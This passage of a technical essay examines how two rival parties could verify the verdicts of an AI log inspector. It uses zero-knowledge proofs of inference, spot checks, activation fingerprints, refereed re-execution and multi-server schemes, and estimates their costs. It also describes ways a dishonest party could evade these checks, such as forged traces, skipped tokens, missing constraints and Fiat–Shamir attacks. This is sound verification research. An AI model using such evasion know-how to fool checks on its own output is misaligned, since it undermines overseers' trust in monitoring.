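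The third model, Qwen3-32B, fits less well, and its fixed time comes out close to zero. Its captured GPU commands didn't fit in memory for the two larger workloads, so the prover had to run without replaying them, and the runs with four texts varied between 462 and 512 seconds for reasons Solberg did not find. The estimate for the verdict may also be too low. Solberg's real proofs took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as the central predictions of a cost model written before the prover existed. An error at the top of that range would raise the price of the verdict from about $10 to about $25.

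### Memory and proof size

Sable can't yet produce this proof. Solberg tried a text of 32,768 tokens on a shortened model, and the GPU ran out of memory while computing the first trace values. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a similar limit in Attestable's prover for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which stops at 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can read. Attestable has not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis.

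Attention causes the problem, and it once did in ordinary inference too, as three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) recounts. Before 2022, processing a million tokens would have taken over 130 TB of GPU memory, not counting the weights, mostly to store a table of scores between all pairs of positions. FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks, removed the need to store that table. Later models also store much less about each earlier token, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash now handles a million tokens in 890 MB.

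A prover can't discard the table so easily, because in Sable the exponential of every score comes from a lookup and the prover has to commit to it. For 16,384 tokens, one layer's share of the trace is about 38 GB at four bytes per number. Fitting the same kind of formula to Solberg's counts of committed values gives 1.6 TB per layer at 131,072 tokens, so the prover would have to divide each layer further. Proving each of the 40 attention heads separately would reduce each piece to about 40 GB, close to what the GPU handles now. Solberg has not built this, but nothing in the proof system seems to rule it out.

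The computer would also need more main memory. Sable needs 175 GiB for 16,384 tokens, and the fitted formula gives about 2.5 TB for 131,072. Most of that would hold the counts for the lookup argument. Each chunk of lookups needs a count for each of the 67 million table rows, and a text of 131,072 tokens needs at least 25,000 chunks. At one byte per count, the counts take up about 1.7 TB. The prover could keep them on disk, or a redesigned system could avoid them by using a larger prime or the lookup argument of Eagen and Haböck.

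A single GPU rented for $2.50 an hour probably wouldn't come with 2.5 TB of memory. The prover might have to rent an eight-GPU server and use only one of the GPUs, which would raise the price to about $76. If the prover could use all eight, the proof would take about half an hour and the price would stay near $10.

The proof would be about 10 GB. Sable stores its trace in columns of at most 2²³ numbers, and each proof reveals 2,448 bytes from every column. Longer texts need more columns, from about 91,000 at 16,384 tokens to about 3 million at 131,072. Checking the proof would take about 20 minutes on one processor core, if checking time grows the way proof size does. Two states that exchange a few proofs a year could easily manage both the file size and the checking time. Nested proofs would make the file much smaller, but no one has completed them yet.

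### A trillion-parameter inspector

For a larger inspector, take a mixture of experts like Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active. FlashProve's rate for a full batch is 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token. At this rate, the part of the work that grows in proportion to the text takes

131,072 × 32 billion × 0.56 picoseconds ≈ 2,350 seconds

or about 39 minutes. The rate comes from batches of 24,576 tokens in total, in which the fixed work on the weights is probably still a noticeable part of the time. In a text five times as long, that part should shrink, so 39 minutes may be slightly too high.

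FlashProve tested texts of only 1,024 tokens, so its timings show almost nothing about attention in long texts. If the model has 60 layers with 64 heads each, and every layer attends to the whole text, there are 3.3 × 10¹³ pairs, which take about five hours at Sable's rate of about 0.55 nanoseconds per pair. The complete proof then takes about 5.7 GPU-hours, or $14 if the H100 costs as much as Solberg's GPU.

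The estimate for Kimi K3 needs adjusting because only 24 of its 93 layers compare all pairs of positions. The other 69 use linear attention, which updates a fixed-size summary with each token, so the work in those layers grows only in proportion to the sequence length. With 96 heads in each of the 24 full layers, attention takes about three hours to prove. The steps that depend on the 104 billion active parameters take another 2.1 hours.

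| Inspector, reading 131,072 tokens | Fixed and linear work | Attention over all pairs | Total GPU-hours | Price at $2.50 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | $5.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | $9.50 |
| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | $14 |
| Kimi K3, without the running summaries in 69 layers | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | $13 |

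The cost of the proof hardly depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has about 86 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, but its proof costs only about a third more in this estimate. For texts this long, the number of layers that attend to the whole text matters far more than the number of parameters. B could therefore insist on a very large inspector without making the proof unaffordable.

The last two rows are much less certain than the first two. They combine the speeds of two provers that ran on different GPUs, and only FlashProve's proofs hide the weights. FlashProve's rate may also underestimate the proving time for Kimi K3. Proving takes longer per weight when the tables of weights are small. A table in one of K3's experts has about 3,584 by 3,072 entries, much larger than in Qwen3-30B-A3B but much smaller than in Qwen2.5-32B. In the fit for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the linear part takes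 about 1.9 picoseconds per active parameter per token. At that rate, K3's 2.1 hours would become about seven, and the price would rise to about $25.

Nobody has measured a proof of K3's linear attention. The running summary is harder to prove than its small size suggests, because an integer model would have to round it repeatedly over 131,072 tokens, and the errors could build up. A designer would first have to find an integer version that stays accurate.

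A and B pay separately for the weight commitment, once per model version. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to 400 billion parameters. At the same rate, a trillion parameters would take about 98 minutes, and Kimi K3 would take about 4.5 hours and cost about $11. If ten verdicts shared that commitment, it would add about $1.10 to the cost of each.

The main memory a prover needs grows with the model's total number of parameters. In the 290 GB that Razzaq gives for FlashProve, the 4-bit weights fill 232 GB. They would fill 580 GB for a model with a trillion parameters and 1.6 TB for Kimi K3. The prover would also need to store the values that pass between layers. In Sable's format, these take up about 440 GB for Kimi K3 at this length, bringing the total to at least 2 TB. Servers with that much memory exist, and the weights could also be kept on fast disks, since the prover uses them one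 layer at a time.

There is no good basis for estimating the proof's size. FlashProve reports 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens but not how the size grows with length. In Sable's format, the trillion-parameter model's exponentials alone would add almost 10 GB.

The most promising way to reduce these costs is to use a model that compares fewer pairs. If five out of six layers in Qwen2.5-32B attended only to the previous 4,096 tokens, the number of pairs at 131,072 tokens would fall by 78 percent, and the proof would take about 1.1 hours instead of 3.8. Compressed attention like that in DeepSeek's recent models should also help, provided it compares each position with fewer stored entries. Developers adopted these designs to serve long texts more cheaply, so A and B would not have to commission a special model.

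### An inspector that works as an agent

The estimates so far assume that the inspector receives all its evidence at the start. An agent would search the logs, read what it finds and decide where to look next. If it only adds to its text, one pass at the end is still enough. The proof would have to distinguish the tokens the model wrote from the search results inserted between them, and check the model's choices only for the tokens it wrote. Sable's claim allows only one prompt followed by one reply, so it would need a small extension.

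Without that extension, A would have to prove each step separately, each time including all the text before it. For an agent that reaches 131,072 tokens in 50 equal steps, the formula for Qwen2.5-32B gives a total of 69 GPU-hours and $172, about 18 times as much as a single pass.

The search results also need a separate guarantee. Solberg points out that such inserted text belongs in the claim only if the verifier can check where it came from, and Song says a proof does not cover whether outside tools' results are true. If A's search program left out one incriminating entry, the inspector would still reason correctly about the rest. A would have to commit to the complete logs beforehand and prove that each result followed from them. For a simple search, that should take far less work than proving the model's run.

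Many agents also edit their text, for example by replacing the oldest part with a summary when the text becomes too long. The intermediate values at all later positions depend on the text before them, so the values from the earlier pass no longer apply and the prover needs another pass over the edited text.

This can save money. Reading about a million tokens in eight stretches of 131,072 takes eight passes, or about 30 GPU-hours and $76, compared with $560 for a single pass over all of it. However, the inspector would have to rely on its summaries. Frequent small edits would be more expensive. An agent whose text stays near 131,072 tokens and that drops an old entry at each of 50 steps could need 50 full passes, costing about $480 in total.

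Each edit also gives A a chance to cheat between two valid proofs, by removing an awkward passage and saying that the agent removed it. The claim therefore has to include the editing rule, and each proof has to start from exactly the text that the previous one left. Song's design links the responses in a conversation this way, by committing to the hidden state before and after each one. If a different model writes the summaries, it needs its own weight commitment and its own proofs.

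### What limits a rare verdict

The price of the proof is not a serious obstacle for a verdict that A and B need once a month. Even if the $10 estimate were too low by a factor of 100, the proof would cost $1,000, probably less than an inspector's flight to the site.

Testing the inspector would cost more than proving a verdict. Tests of an open model don't need proofs, because both sides can repeat the runs. If proving takes about 40 times as long as running, as in Solberg's measurements, one test run with 131,072 tokens takes about six minutes. Ten thousand tests would take roughly 950 GPU-hours, or $2,400. Paying people to write and judge the test cases would cost far more.

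No measured prover handles even 32,768 tokens of a model this size, so length and memory are obstacles today. Dividing the work further and using a larger server can overcome both, so they are mainly engineering problems. An inspector based on Kimi K3 would also need an integer version of its linear attention and a prover for it. This work may go faster than it once did, since 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that Claude did most of the complex work on FlashProve, including much of the code, testing and review.

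Fidelity will probably take longer to settle. Solberg compared the integer models with their originals on Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, a sixty-fourth of the length assumed here, and Sable's rounding of small attention weights to zero may do more harm in longer texts. An integer inspector could pass every short test and still miss a pattern spread thinly over thousands of log entries. A and B can test for this without a prover, since the integer model also runs as ordinary software. They could start now, while someone else builds the prover, and learn early whether the integer inspector is worth proving.

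### What limits continuous monitoring

The cost of computing matters more when there are many verdicts. A thousand verdicts a day, each on 131,072 tokens, would keep about 160 GPUs busy and cost $9,500 a day, or about $3.5 million a year. A state or a large AI company could afford that. Dividing the logs into short pieces would reduce the cost substantially, but the inspector would then miss connections between the pieces. Sable takes about 15 milliseconds per token when it proves four texts of 4,096 tokens together, compared with an estimated 105 milliseconds per token for one text of 131,072 tokens.

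Proving the verdicts of an inspector that reads everything a data centre's AI systems write would take much more computation. Suppose the inspector needs 1 percent as much computing power as the systems it watches. At the overhead of 70 to 95 times that Pogorelec reports for FlashProve, proving all its verdicts would take another 70 to 95 percent of those systems' computing power. A would have to nearly double its data centre to prove that the inspector ran correctly. Better engineering could lower that figure, but as long as proving takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model, A and B could realistically prove only a small share of the verdicts.

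## Random spot checks and cheaper kinds of verification

A and B can't prove everything that a monitoring inspector writes because that would take too much compute, but they can prove a random sample. Sampling catches frequent cheating with little compute, but it will almost always miss a single false verdict. Researchers have also designed checks that don't use proofs. Most take far less compute, but they either miss some kinds of cheating or rely on conditions that a proof doesn't need, such as a verifier who holds the weights or two servers that don't collude.

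### Proving a random sample

A daily spot check has three steps:

1. **Commit.** A hashes each output together with its input, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, and sends B the root and the number of outputs.
2. **Draw.** B picks a few positions in the list at random.
3. **Prove.** A proves the runs at those positions and shows that they match the root.

The prover has to commit to its outputs before it learns which positions the verifier will check. Otherwise it could answer honestly at those positions and cheat everywhere else. The verifier also has to count a missing proof as a failed one, or the prover could avoid being caught by declining to prove its false outputs.

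If a fraction f of the outputs is false and B checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false output is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the inspector produces 10,000 outputs a day and A falsifies 1 percent of them. If B checks 100, the chance of catching A is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 300 checks it is 95 percent, and with 459 it is 99 percent. The total number of outputs hardly matters, so 459 checks would work about as well for ten million. But if A falsifies only one output in 10,000, B has just a 1 percent chance of finding it with 100 checks.

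B has to choose the positions. If A derived them from a hash of the root, it could keep changing its list slightly until the positions missed every false output. With 100 checks and 1 percent of outputs false, that happens in 37 percent of draws, so A would need only about three attempts.

B also has to know that the list is complete. The root binds A only to the outputs it reports, so B needs an independent record, for example from a device that hashes everything leaving the data centre.

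### How much a small budget can check

In a 2026 online discussion about verifying limits on AI training, one participant argued that sampling makes even an enormous overhead tolerable. In the participant's tests on tiny models, proving a token took over a million times as long as computing it. A data centre that used 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs could prove one token in a billion. A cheater could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens, or a few gigabytes of text, before being caught, which the participant didn't find very worrying.

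Another participant consulted specialists in proof systems, who found that this estimate left out the context. A token depends on all the text before it, so its proof has to cover that text too. With 10,000 tokens of context, the same budget would prove only about one token in ten trillion.

However, a proof that covers the whole context can also check every token the model wrote in it. B should therefore draw whole requests instead of single tokens. The proof then covers the same text as the original run, and the extra factor of 10,000 disappears.

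FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times, so 0.1 percent of the computing power is enough to prove one request in 72,000 to 94,000. At the higher overhead, a data centre with 100 million requests a day would prove about 1,060 of them, which would take one H100 less than three hours. If A falsified 1 percent of the requests, the chance that a day's checks would miss all the falsified ones would be about one in 40,000. If A falsified only 10,000 requests a day, B would have a 10 percent chance of catching A on any one day and a 96 percent chance within a month.

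Random spot checks are good enough for monitoring, where A would have to cheat many times to hide anything large, but useless for a single decisive verdict, because B would check it with a probability of at most one in 72,000. To deter A from cheating on that verdict, the penalty would have to be about 72,000 times what A stands to gain. A penalty that large might be possible for a company that saves a fraction of a cent by using a cheaper model, but hardly for a state hiding a forbidden training run.

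A therefore has to prove a decisive verdict directly, which costs roughly $10 by the earlier estimate. A has also committed to every routine output, so B can demand a proof of any that later turns out to matter, as long as A has kept the input.

### Opening random paths through a trace

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces a full proof with random checks within a single run. The prover runs the model and commits to its trace with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks one number in the model's output at random. The prover opens the numbers in the layer below that feed into it, along with the committed weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes the output number. The verifier then picks one of those lower numbers at random and checks it the same way, continuing down to the input, which it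 already knows.

Checking a path that passes through every layer would work better than checking isolated numbers, because many of those numbers would be in early layers, where related models hardly differ.

For Llama-2-7B on a consumer GPU, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The opened path is about 3.4 MB, and zkLLM's proof is 183 kB. Some of the difference in speed may come from the length of the text, since the committed trace covered only 64 positions.

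The method relies on the statistical assumption that models with different outputs also differ in many of their intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama-2-7B and its base model. They gave both models 25 texts and measured how far the base model's trace departed from what the chat model's weights would produce. The average discrepancy rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

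The experiments also included attempts to forge traces. One attack searched for intermediate values that would lead to a chosen output. Across about 3.5 million paths, the average discrepancy along a path never fell below 0.37. Another attack swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searched for values that would support the swap. Its minimum discrepancy was lower, at 0.031, but still detectable.

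In a much simpler attack, A could run the real inspector and then change a single number in the trace, the final score of the token "not". In Qwen2.5-32B, a random path has a one in 152,064 chance of starting at that score. B would need about 105,000 paths for a 50% chance of finding the change, which would take up about 360 GB at 3.4 MB each. B could instead check every final score, but A could then change a few numbers one layer down. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

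The openings also reveal weights and intermediate values. The verifier has to send its random choices itself, as in the spot check. The method is therefore best suited to catching a company that regularly serves a cheaper model.

### Fingerprints of activations

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint with its answer. For every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them as a polynomial that maps each activation's position to its value.

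Suppose the two largest activations are 7 at position 2 and 4 at position 5. Modulo 13, the line 9 − x passes through both points, so the provider sends only the line's two coefficients. If the verifier's own run also has its two largest activations at positions 2 and 5, evaluating the line at those positions gives 7 and 4. A fingerprint of 128 activations takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations for 32 tokens.

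To check a fingerprint, the verifier runs the same model over the finished text in a single pass, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. It then compares its own largest activations with the fingerprint. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones, so the comparison works even if the two sides use different GPUs. The verifier still needs the weights, the full text and a computer that can run the model.

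In tests with 2,000 prompts, the fingerprints distinguished four models without error. They also revealed changes to the system prompt, including an instruction to always praise tacos. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit floating point was small, so a provider might make that substitution undetected.

A larger gap is that the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text. Ong and colleagues note that a provider can write the answer with a cheaper model and then run the real one over it to get a valid fingerprint. Similarly, A could type "compliant" by hand. B could catch this by checking each token's score in its own run. But if the inspector is an integer model, that run reproduces A's results exactly, so B doesn't need the fingerprint.

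Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass designed CommitLLM as a compromise between fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs. It is also for models with public weights. The provider keeps its normal GPU service while making commitments and answering audits.

### Settling a dispute between two runs

If the weights are public and B may read the logs, B can rerun the inspector. Should its result differ from A's, a tribunal has to find out which side is wrong, preferably without running the model itself. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a method for this in 2013, called refereed delegation. Anchuri and colleagues adapt it to neural networks:

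1. A and B each run the model and commit to the trace as one long list. Next to each number, they store a hash of all the numbers before it.
2. The referee has both sides open the middle entry. If their entries differ, the traces first diverge at or before that point. If they match, the traces diverge later.
3. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it finds an entry on which the two sides agree, followed by one on which they differ.
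4. Both sides open the values and weights that produce the disputed number, and the referee computes it.

If two traces of eight numbers diverge at the sixth, the search compares the fourth entries, which match, then the sixth, which differ, then the fifth, which match. The referee therefore computes only the sixth number. The hashes ensure that when two entries match, all the earlier ones do too. Without them, the traces could differ at the third number but happen to agree at the fourth, which would send the search in the wrong direction.

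The trace of a 16,384-token text in Qwen2.5-32B contains roughly 600 billion numbers, so the search takes 40 rounds. The last step might be a sum of 27,648 products, which a laptop can compute almost instantly.

The method works if at least one side is honest. This is reasonable to assume of rivals, since B has a strong reason to expose a false verdict from A. It also needs the integer model, so that two honest sides always get the same result. When nothing is secret, this takes far less computation than a proof, because the inspector only has to run twice. It fails if A and B agree to report the same false verdict, for example to deceive the other members of a treaty.

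Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism use this method optimistically, which means they accept every result unless someone challenges it. A and B could do the same with routine outputs. But if B never reran any of them, nobody would notice a false one.

### Hidden test tokens

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses the secrecy of multi-party computation to test a group of servers that run a model together. The client inserts three test tokens at random positions in its prompt and sets the attention so that they interact only with each other. The servers return the model's scores (logits) for every position without knowing which tokens are tests. The client compares the test tokens' scores with a table that a trusted party computed from the real model.

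These scores work as a fingerprint of the model. The total difference in scores between honest runs was at most 11. It was at least 471 after the model had trained for one step on one example, and at least 3,499 for an 8-bit version. The client can therefore set a threshold of 15 to 20 for the total difference.

The test tokens show which model ran, but the servers could still skip part of the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens, they have only about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing the positions of all three test tokens. But if they leave out one token at random, they avoid the test tokens 97 percent of the time. They can't choose a particular log entry to omit, because they can't read the text, but even a random omission might change a verdict.

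A second version adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to all the ordinary tokens, and a small extra network identifies the pattern from the model's output at each position. A server that skips a token then escapes detection at most 1 percent of the time. But the network identifies the pattern correctly only about 99 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest run on 128 tokens would fail the check about 72 percent of the time. The client would have to tolerate some mismatches, which would let the servers skip some tokens.

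Pal and colleagues ran this version on Llama-2-7B with SIGMA, a system for two-party computation. One output token took 22.1 seconds on an A100, compared with 369.7 seconds for a zkLLM proof. For 100 tokens, the times were 2,260 and 35,860 seconds. They report an overall speedup of about 15 times.

That comparison is unfair to zkLLM because it counts a separate proof for every token, when a single pass over the finished text could cover all 100. That pass would probably take less than the 803 seconds Sun and colleagues needed for 2,048 tokens of a model nearly twice as large, also on an A100. Newer provers have removed the advantage even for single tokens. The 22.1 seconds is about 24 picoseconds per parameter per token, while FlashProve takes 3.6 picoseconds by the same measure for a single request, although on a newer GPU.

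Unlike FlashProve, the method hides the prompt from the servers. A could use it to have outsiders run the inspector on its logs without showing them the logs. But the check would convince only A. Even if A later revealed the positions of the test tokens, B couldn't rule out that A had told the servers the positions in advance.

### Servers that must not collude

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also divides a query between two servers, but without slowing them down. Matrix products are easy to divide this way. In the simplest scheme, a client with the secret number 5 sends 11 to one server and 7 to the other, which add up to 5 modulo 13, so each server sees only a random number. If the weight is 3, the servers return 7 and 8, which add up to 2, the correct value of 3 × 5 modulo 13.

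The full protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. A client can use Llama 2-70B, which takes up 140 GB, with only 179 MB of local storage. The client checks the results with data that the model's owner publishes along with the weights. The protocol tolerates cheating by either of the two servers, as long as they don't work together.

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) note in *Maverick* that this check also requires a trusted party to prepare the data. If that party colluded with a server, false results could pass the check. An international agency that held A's logs could use A and B as its two servers, since rivals have little reason to collude, but they would still have to agree on who prepares the data.

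Merbaum and colleagues' system, Maverick (unrelated to the Llama model of the same name), needs only one server and no trusted party. The server computes the matrix products, and the client does everything else, including attention. The client verifies the products with a version of Freivalds' check. The original check saves no work when a model writes one token at a time, so Maverick uses a weight table that anyone can encode in advance with an error-correcting code. As in a hash-based commitment, one wrong number in the result would change a large part of the encoded result, so the client can detect it by checking a few random places.

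With this method, a laptop can generate 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB graphics card can generate 24 to 33. The server does almost no extra work. Unlike path openings and fingerprints, the check has only a negligible chance of missing even a single wrong number in a product.

Maverick would therefore suit B very well if the weights are public, B may read the logs, and the text is short. Merbaum and colleagues say that storing the encoded tables is the main bottleneck. For long texts, attention would be another bottleneck. With Qwen2.5-32B and 131,072 tokens, attention takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, and a laptop that does 100 billion per second would need about 16 hours to do them.

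The table lists what each method requires and which cheating it can miss.

| Method | Who must hold the weights | Who must be honest | Cheating that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of a random sample | prover | nobody | rare false outputs, including a single false verdict |
| Random paths through a trace | prover | nobody | changes to a few numbers in the trace |
| TOPLOC | provider and verifier | nobody | text that the model read but didn't write, unless the verifier also checks the scores |
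| Refereed re-execution | both sides | at least one side, and the referee | a false result on which both sides agree |
| Hidden test tokens | servers | at least one server, and whoever prepared the table of scores | a few skipped tokens |
| Two servers | both servers | whoever prepared the checking data; the servers must not collude | false results, if a server colludes with whoever prepared the data |
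| Maverick | server, and the client in encoded form | nobody | none, except with negligible probability |

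## Faults in proof systems and questions a valid proof leaves open

Solberg's error bound for Sable, 2⁻¹⁰³, assumes that the verifier checks every required equation. If a programmer leaves out one of these checks, A may be able to forge a verdict every time it tries. B can also be misled when the software has no errors, because the claim A proves may leave out something B cares about.

### Missing constraints

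*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities in software for SNARKs, which are short, non-interactive proofs that can also hide the prover's secrets. The reports date from 2018 to 2024, and most come from security audits, largely of blockchain systems.

| Where the fault was | Faults | Faults that let a prover prove something false |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for a particular computation | 99 | 94 |
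| Prover, verifier or setup software | 23 | 17 |
| Application around the proof system | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler that produces the equations | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

Of the 99 faults in the equations, 95 were missing constraints. For example, suppose a circuit has to output twice the square root of a number. The prover supplies the root as advice, and the circuit checks only that its square equals the number. Modulo 13, 3 and 10 both square to 9, so the prover can report either 6 or 7. The circuit needs a range check to rule out the second root.

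The most common cause, mistakes in translating ordinary program logic into equations, accounted for 34 faults. Another 25 came from missing limits on a component's inputs, sometimes because its author expected another part of the system to enforce them. In 14 cases, the program computed a value correctly but no equation required that value, so a dishonest prover could replace it with any other.

These faults are worse than most because they bypass the error bound. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) notes that a missing check lets a prover prove a weaker statement than intended with probability one, while an unnecessary check makes some honest claims unprovable. Honest users soon notice an unnecessary check, but every honest proof still passes when a check is missing, so ordinary tests don't reveal the fault. Testers have to attempt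 forgeries, as Solberg did with wrapped values in Sable.

As of 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged zero-knowledge proof leaves little evidence, and a state that found a fault would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

The survey doesn't show how likely a fault is in a proof of inference, because it counts reported faults but not the systems without any. A language model repeats a few kinds of steps in every layer, so reviewers have far fewer different equations to read than the model's size suggests, but an error in one would recur in every layer.

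### When the hash goes wrong

The Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random questions with hashes, has its own faults. The simplest fault is leaving something out of the hash. The forum article *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* gives an example in which the prover claims to know the number x that satisfies P = xG, where P is a public elliptic-curve point. The prover sends a point R, receives a question c and answers with a number z. The verifier checks that zG = R + cP.

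If c is a hash of R alone, a cheating prover can pick R at random, compute c, choose any z, and then solve the equation for P. The proof passes even though the prover doesn't know x. Including P in the hash prevents this. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a fault of this type, known as Frozen Heart, that affected standard implementations of the proof system Plonk. They attribute it to incomplete descriptions in the original papers, so a programmer could follow those papers faithfully and still write an unsafe verifier.

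*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard proof system based on GKR. The attack works even when the hash leaves nothing out. Whatever hash function the designers choose, an attacker can construct a circuit for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false claim. The attacker can also turn an honest circuit into one that computes the same function but allows a false proof of any desired output. Roughly, the malicious circuit computes the hash itself, so its values can be arranged to pass at the one point the verifier will check.

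Security proofs for the transform usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function, which no circuit could compute in advance. The attack shows that this assumption can fail for a real proof system, though the cryptography blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* calls it "wildly contrived". The attack requires a specially built circuit, and nobody has shown that an ordinary one is vulnerable.

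Designers still use the transform. Sable, published more than a year later, relies on it, and Solberg's analysis keeps the assumption of a perfectly random hash. Sable's circuit comes from a published integer function, which a dishonest prover cannot change. A and B should likewise agree on the exact circuit and review it, because Khovratovich and colleagues showed that knowing which function a circuit computes isn't enough. Designers can also choose a hash that takes more steps to compute than the circuit can perform.

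This second defence conflicts with some extensions A and B might want. A nested proof has to compute the inner verifier's hashes, and Solberg plans to use the same hash function, BLAKE3, everywhere. A proof about hidden logs also computes hashes inside the circuit. Neither is known to be vulnerable, but reviewers should examine these two most closely.

B could add some protection with one extra message. After A has committed to its trace, B sends a fresh random number, and A includes it in all later hashes. A can't have built the trace around a number that B hadn't yet chosen. To accept that the number came after the commitment, a tribunal would have to trust B or a reliable timestamp.

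### What a machine-checked proof covers

Researchers can reduce errors in the underlying mathematics by writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step of a proof. FlashProve uses Lean to prove its protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. It also includes a verifier written in Lean, with a proof that the verifier accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem.

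The Lean verifier is slow, so FlashProve has a faster one in C++ for everyday use. Pogorelec reports that the two gave the same result on every test proof, but the C++ verifier could still accept a forgery that the Lean verifier rejects. B could run both for a verdict that comes only once a month.

Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Someone has to compare them by hand, and the developers provide an interactive viewer to help. The developers also did not formally verify the prover. A fault in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, so it poses little risk to B. But it could expose secrets while the proofs remained valid, for example if the prover used predictable numbers as masks. The company that owns the weights, or A if its logs are secret, therefore has the strongest reason to examine the prover.

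Song's 28 Lean modules cover parts of the FlashProve-Next protocol. They contain no unfinished proofs and include executable verifiers. Solberg proves Sable's soundness on paper and leaves a machine-checked proof for future work.

Formal verification in Lean has already exposed an error in a related protocol. The company Succinct designed VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs, and its security rests on some thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct had Anthropic's Claude models translate the main theorems into Lean and prove them. The VEIL paper had called one protocol perfectly zero-knowledge, which means that a simulator without the secrets could produce exchanges with exactly the same probabilities as real ones. The Lean work showed that the probabilities differ very slightly. Human readers had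 missed this error, though it makes no practical difference because the Fiat–Shamir transform weakens the guarantee anyway.

The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas many formal proofs written by hand take about ten times as long. Most of that time went into the definitions and theorem statements, which Lean cannot check against their intended meaning. Claude sometimes defined dishonest provers that were too weak, because they lacked information that a real attacker would have by that point in the protocol. A theorem about such provers may be true, but it wouldn't protect B from a real attacker. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, recommends that people write the definitions and leave only the proofs to the AI.

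### From the theorem to the program

A theorem about a protocol protects B only if the program follows that protocol. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 processor instructions in SP1 Hypercube, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, checked the Lean files and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of them.

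Three of the gaps show how a file of accepted proofs can mislead:

- One theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, because of a copying error. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem, although it said nothing about the instruction.
- The theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory compared them with an instruction that loads one byte. Their proofs were also unfinished, but finishing them would not have helped.
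- The theorem for a jump instruction excluded inputs for which SP1 failed to clear the last bit of an address. A standard test suite found the error. The prover crashed on these inputs, so the fault prevented honest proofs but did not allow false ones.

Gunton found no way to forge a proof through these gaps, and the first was easy to repair. But someone who read only the announcement would have misunderstood what Succinct and Nethermind had proved. A and B should have their own experts read each theorem's assumptions and check that at least one real case satisfies them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) also advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

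Security proofs can cover a protocol's software as well as its design. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference software, down to the unmodified machine code. Lean checked all of the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. A verifier for proofs of inference runs on an ordinary processor, so the same approach could probably work for FlashProve's C++ verifier. Reading 26,000 lines would be a modest expense for two states.

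### Why each side would write its own verifier

B won't want to rely on a verifier that A wrote, since A could have left out a check on purpose, and A worries that B's verifier might reject valid proofs. If each side writes its own from the published specification, both verifiers can check every proof. If they disagree, one of them has an error or the specification is ambiguous.

Lean's developers took a similar approach after finding errors in the program that checks Lean proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four more checkers that now come with the language. One has a proof that its method is consistent. Another is a translation of that checker into a different programming language, so an error in one compiler is unlikely to affect both.

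Two verifiers don't protect against an error in the specification, because if it omits a range check, both teams will omit it too. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a stronger defence, in which the prover has to produce valid proofs in two different proof systems. The process would halt if the systems disagreed, so A and B would need a procedure for resolving disagreements. Sable and FlashProve can't yet serve as such a pair, because they use different integer models and might correctly prove different verdicts. A and B would need two provers for the same integer model. By the earlier estimate, a second proof would add about $10 to the cost of a verdict.

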